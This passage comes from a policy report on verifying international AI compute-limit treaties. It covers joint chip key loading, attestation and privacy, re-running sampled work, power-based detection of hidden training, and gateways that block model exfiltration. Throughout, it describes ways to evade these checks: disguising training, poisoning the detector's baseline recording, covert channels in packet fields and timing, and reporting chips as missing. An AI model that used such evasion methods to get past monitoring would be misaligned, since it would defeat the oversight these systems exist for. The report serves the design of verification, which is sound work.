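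3. The chip adds the three numbers to get its private key, *sk* = *r* + *a* + *b*, and publishes the public key *pk*.
4. Both states check that *pk* = *r*·*G* + *a*·*G* + *b*·*G*. Each then signs a certificate for *pk*.

If the maker had rigged the chip's random numbers and knew *r*, it still wouldn't know *a* or *b*. The chip has to publish *r*·*G* before it receives *a* and *b*. Otherwise a rigged chip could choose *r* so that the sum was a number its maker already knew. Verifiers would accept only keys with certificates from both states, so somebody who stole Nvidia's certificate key could no longer use it alone to pass off a fake GPU as real.

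Joint loading requires both states to have people on site to check that they are loading a real chip and not a laptop. At a minute per chip, one station would need two weeks of non-stop work to load 20,000 chips. Keys for the main post-quantum signatures are also harder to combine. Most importantly, the finished key is inside the chip, where a hidden circuit could still leak it afterwards, so joint loading protects against a dishonest certificate authority much better than against a dishonest designer.

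### Copyright locks, surveillance and privacy

Some people object to this hardware even when they have no dispute with the country that makes it, because companies have often used it to control their customers. To play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, a PC needed Intel's SGX, which kept the owner from extracting the film. Intel later dropped SGX from its consumer processors, so owners of newer PCs could not play discs they had bought. Printer makers use authentication chips to reject other companies' ink.

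A government could use attestation in a similar way, by requiring AI services to run software that records every conversation. Gloria Z, who wants to use TEEs for AI governance, considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of governance one of the worst possible failures.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed "owner override". It would let owners make their computers attest to any software they liked, so that film studios and websites could not use attestation to dictate what people ran. This would suit home computers well, but it would defeat the purpose of AI governance, where the verifier needs evidence the owner cannot fake. A better compromise is to require such evidence only from data-centre AI chips, not from personal devices.

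Defenders of the hardware reply that it can also protect users. A TEE can keep a cloud company from reading its customers' questions, and Gloria Z argues that safety rules need not undo this. A filter could run inside the TEE and pass suspicious conversations to a second private system, which would decide how to handle them. Users could prove they were old enough for a service without revealing their identities. Independent auditors could use attestations to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

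This reply depends on outsiders being able to read the software. If a law required the use of a program that copied every conversation to the police, and required its source code to be kept secret, users could confirm the program's hash without learning what it did with their conversations.

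## How would the devices work together to verify an agreement between states?

Two states that distrust each other's chips would want several kinds of evidence that fail in different ways, so that their agreement does not depend on a single device. In a hypothetical agreement, states A and B each declare all their AI data centres and promise that no training run will exceed 10²⁴ operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would set a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run. The treaty would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations, and would ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. At 40% efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to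 reach 10²⁴ operations. The limit is low by today's standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Suppose state A declares a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reports that the chips were used that year to answer customers' questions and train a few small models. Following Baker and colleagues, we can divide state B's task into checking accuracy, compliance and completeness, with completeness checked separately for declared and undeclared sites.

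| What B wants to know | What the devices contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: did the chips do the declared work? | TEEs attest to the software that loaded; guarantee processors sign logs | Repeating a sample of the work |
| Compliance: did every run stay under the limit? | Guarantee processors add up operations across chips; HSMs let both states approve larger runs | An agreed definition of a run, and people to judge unclear cases |
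| Completeness at declared sites: did the chips do anything else? | Secure elements and PUFs identify the chips; guarantee processors record idle time | Power and network measurements, inspections |
| Completeness elsewhere: are there other sites? | Location checks show which registered chips have gone silent | Production records, satellites, informants and intelligence |

In practice the evidence would build up over a chip's life.

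1. When the agreement starts, the states take a census of existing chips from the makers' records, and inspectors compare it with what is in the racks. New chips enter the registry at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, would allocate new devices to buyers at random, so that someone who had sabotaged a batch could not then buy that batch.
2. At the site, each chip answers a challenge with its own key, and inspectors check the seals on some of the enclosures.
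3. While the chips work, the hardware hashes their programs, data and results. B receives the hashes, and A keeps the data.
4. B later picks some of the hashes at random. A has to send the matching data to a neutral data centre.
5. The neutral data centre repeats the work, checks it against the rule and releases only a verdict.
6. Meters and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all of the site's capacity.

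Harack and colleagues proposed the neutral data centre, which both states would build and guard together. Neither could read the other's data inside it. B could also run secret tests on A's models there. The hashes could come from confidential computing, which some chips already support, or from new devices on the network. Using both would give B two independent roots of trust.

This building would be the most sensitive part of the system because it would hold samples of both states' most valuable models. Its advantage is that the states would have to protect only one building to such a high standard, rather than every data centre in both countries. They could control its software with jointly held keys, so that neither could change it alone.

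### Repeating a sample of the work

AI chips can produce different results when they repeat the same computation. They round every intermediate result, so the order of the additions matters. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1001. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in a language model, the order often depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment.

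Rounding differences can accumulate over a training run until the repeated run produces different weights, according to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). An honest state could then fail the check, and a dishonest state could blame its failure on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a cheat could use the leeway rounding creates to hide messages in a model's output or conceal extra computation.

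The same work found that repeated inference matches bit for bit, without changing how the software calculates, as long as the verifier knows the key factors that affect the result. *DiFR* predicts that verifiers will still need statistical comparisons where hardware and software vary. A treaty could require exact matches by having A record those factors, but the neutral data centre would then need to stock every type of chip that A uses.

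For training, A could save the model's weights at regular intervals. The neutral data centre would start from one saved copy and repeat the training only up to the next, which gives rounding errors little time to grow. Each run would also have to start from either random weights generated from a declared number or the final weights of another declared run. Otherwise A could stop a long run halfway and present the second half as a new one. Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved such protocols secure or built a system that could handle a frontier training run.

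B needs to repeat very little of the work. If A has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including a false one, however many records there are, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. But even repeating all the declared work would not reveal work that A had left out.

### A secret run at a declared site

A could be truthful about everything it declares and still divert 100 of its 10,000 chips to a secret run. In Gloria Z's example, that run reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. If B checks 300 chips at random, using a method that reliably detects misuse, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the diverted chips.

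This assumes that A misuses the same share of the chips whenever B looks. If a check shows only what a chip is doing at that moment, A could instead use the whole site for 28 hours and comply for the rest of the year. B should then spread its checks over random times, and each check's chance of catching the secret run depends on the run's share of the year's total chip time. The site can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and the run's 10²⁴ operations are 0.32% of that. To have a 95% chance of catching the run, B needs about 940 checks a year, or two to three a day, however A spreads the work. At 40% efficiency, the run takes up more chip time, so about 380 checks are enough.

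B could carry out this small number of checks if it had a method that works on a chip whose owner is cheating. Measuring electricity use is attractive because B can own the meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach with a current probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The detector learned the electrical patterns of permitted activity, such as answering requests and idling, and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

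Kimpson disguised training in five ways, for example by alternating it with inference or running both at once. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. During a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

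In April 2026 Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so this is progress. But at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. B could ignore isolated alarms, since a secret run needs far more than a few seconds. Someone would still have to measure how often longer false alarms occur. The test also used a single GPU and a small model, and Kimpson did not try to tailor the disguises to the detector.

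The recording of permitted work is a weak point because B has to make it on A's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed training that ran alongside inference without pauses. A simple test would not have exposed the problem, because the detector showed no sign of a fault and still flagged undisguised training. B therefore has to know exactly what the chip is running during the recording. A TEE is well suited to this because it could attest to the software while inspectors watch the machine.

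### Keeping the result in the building

B could also make a secret run less useful by stopping the finished model from leaving the data centre. The traffic-hashing scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* relies on a gateway that would carry all of a data centre's outside traffic.

Even with hashing, A could smuggle pieces of a model by hiding them in network message fields that normally contain arbitrary numbers. A could also send a coded message by varying the time between packets. The gateway therefore fills those fields with new random numbers and changes the timing. To generate the numbers together, each state first sends the other a hash of its own number. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can choose the result. An optical splitter gives A a copy of everything that goes to B, so A can confirm that B receives only hashes.

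The gateway does not have to close every leak completely. Sending a 140-gigabyte model through a hidden channel would take 35 years at 1,000 bits a second, but only 13 days at a million bits a second.

The proposal estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design doesn't need a processor that both states trust, which removes one of the hardest problems with chips. But it works only if inspectors ensure that no other cable leaves the building and nobody carries out a disk. State A could also keep the secret model inside, use it for weapons research, for example, and smuggle out a short answer.

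### The site that nobody declared

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal an undeclared site, however large the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small such a site would have to be to escape outsiders' notice. The table combines their findings with the time H100-class chips would need at 40% efficiency.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Visible signs |
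|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 7.9 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | Cooling equipment too large for the size of the building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | A very large site, difficult to conceal |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a study in which a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample is small and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of these data centres were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if they are deliberately concealed.

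By these figures, satellites would be of little help in verifying a limit of 10²⁴, because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could reach it in a month. They are much more useful for a limit of 10²⁷, which would take 10,000 chips nearly eight years to reach.

Keeping new chips out of such sites is easier than finding them there. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and that the states could halt production if they had to. The main gap is the chips already sold. They think roughly a million of these may be unaccounted for.

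Information from people could narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest measures to introduce, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A site with 1,000 chips needs few staff, so there may be few people to report it. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings, front companies and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits.

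A state could also hide chips by reporting them as lost. If A had a million registered chips and 1% went "missing", those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. Aarne and Petrie point out that this excuse works only if chips go missing fairly often, so better record-keeping would make it less believable. If the chips needed operating licences, the states could also agree to stop renewing licences for missing chips, and an honest state would lose nothing.

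### Chips without the devices

None of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips now in use has a guarantee processor. Even if manufacturers started adding them immediately, the new chips would not replace the old ones until the 2030s. An agreement made before then would have to cover chips that have no built-in way to verify what computations they ran.

Aarne and Petrie would register the older chips, recall some of them to add the devices, and inspect the rest at random to check that nobody was assembling them into large clusters. They expect a census to achieve high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. They acknowledge that a government could make companies under its control falsify their records.

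Current probes and network gateways work with old chips as well as new ones, so in the early years the evidence would come mostly from outside the chips. Where that evidence is not convincing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off, which a power meter can easily confirm. This is reliable but expensive for the owner, and every improvement in verification would let more chips stay on.

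Gaming graphics cards are also a problem because, as Harack and colleagues note, the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, since a company or state that bought enough for a large cluster would attract attention. That seems reasonable if the limit is high, but a violator would need fewer cards to exceed a lower one.

### How close are the parts to being ready?

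Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Inspections, cloud companies' records and rough power monitoring are available now, while chip registries and software for location checks need some engineering. On-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG and off-switches still need research, and Ansari classes joint control of training runs as speculative. Based on the development and deployment times Ansari cites, on-chip mechanisms begun in April 2026 would come into wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

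Governments may not have much longer than that. They can impose new features on AI chips because so few companies make them, and Ansari thinks this advantage could disappear between 2032 and 2036. Ansari's rating of TEEs is already out of date. Ansari marked them down partly because they protected only one GPU at a time, but Nvidia now supports whole racks.

Harack and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They are more optimistic than Ansari mainly because they rely less on new chips. Devices outside the chip do not need the most advanced factories, and the two states could manufacture them together. Harack and colleagues suggest such devices might be in place after as little as several months of focused work. This is plausible for a single device, but they also say the difficulty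 and cost of installing the network version everywhere are unknown. Five years is therefore the safer figure for a complete system.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about declared sites, partly because switching everything off is always possible. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs and force the limit down. Aarne and Petrie worry less about this because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers should stay ahead and could use their models to defend against weaker ones. They think it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves.

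Which of these views is right depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is that one state will overtake the other, a small hidden site matters little, because its models will lag behind. If any model above some fixed level of ability could cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues fear, a hidden site only has to reach that level once. Falling compute requirements therefore cause the most trouble for treaties like theirs.

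### From company promises to a treaty

An agreement between rivals is the hardest setting for these devices. Ansari compares it with three others.

| Setting | Tools that fit best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, TEE attestation, internal approval of large runs | A company can stop taking part whenever it likes |
| Domestic regulation | The same tools, plus identity checks on cloud customers and legal licences | The regulator's powers end at the border |
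| Bilateral deal | Location checks, remote attestation, controls on exports and chipmaking equipment | Other countries are not bound |
| Multilateral treaty | Inspections, metering inside the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches | Most of the technology does not exist yet |

Remote attestation, which Ansari chooses for a bilateral deal, seems too weak if the two states are rivals, because today's TEEs are not designed to withstand an owner who attacks the hardware. It makes more sense between allies or with inspectors present.

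A deal between two states is simpler to run than a multilateral treaty because each side can check the other directly with equipment it trusts. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A multilateral treaty would cover other countries too, but its smaller members would have to rely on inspections by an international body or on what the major powers chose to tell them.

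The settings can also build on one another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers with only a few flexHEG devices could use them to run safety tests on a finished model and publish results that others can verify. Rivals who saw each other meeting the same standards would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, and the practice could later become a formal agreement. Early use would also show which devices fail under ordinary conditions before a treaty depended on them.

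### After the alarm

A mismatch in a repeated calculation might be due to a secret run, a bug or a badly kept log. B would first ask A for an explanation and more data, then request an inspection at short notice. Baker and colleagues propose presuming a violation if A refuses, as is customary in nuclear verification, so that A gains nothing by keeping inspectors out.

These steps could take longer than the violation. If A used all 10,000 chips at 40% efficiency, it would pass the limit in about three days. Guarantee processors could block the run automatically, but an agreement without them would need a rule that disputed chips stay switched off until the two sides settle the matter. Under that rule, a false alarm would stop permitted work, and B could abuse the rule to slow A down.

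Automatic enforcement can also stop a state from responding quickly when the other cheats. Suppose state A has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. If the chips only verify compliance, state B can resume its own training the day it finds out. If they also enforce the rules, B's chips stay locked, and A keeps its lead until B finds a way to unlock them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless a violator could do decisive damage within hours.

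Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model of whether a state would want to break the agreement. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that leaves first has a 75% chance of winning, provided there is no catastrophe. Leaving is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The state therefore does better to stay if a catastrophe is more than 11% likely, a threshold close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie give. But this threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If winning is worth 2, for example, it rises to 33%. The decision also depends on the risk that leaders perceive, which verification does little to change.

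Finally, someone has to decide whether a violation took place and how to respond. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. It also puts the United States and China on the council that governs the agreement, so if one accused the other, the accused would help decide the case. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response for future work.

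Aarne and Petrie cite Operation Outside the Box as an example of intelligence agencies supporting international inspectors. In that 2007 operation, Israel bombed a building in Syria that it had identified as a secret nuclear reactor, and the inspectors investigated afterwards.
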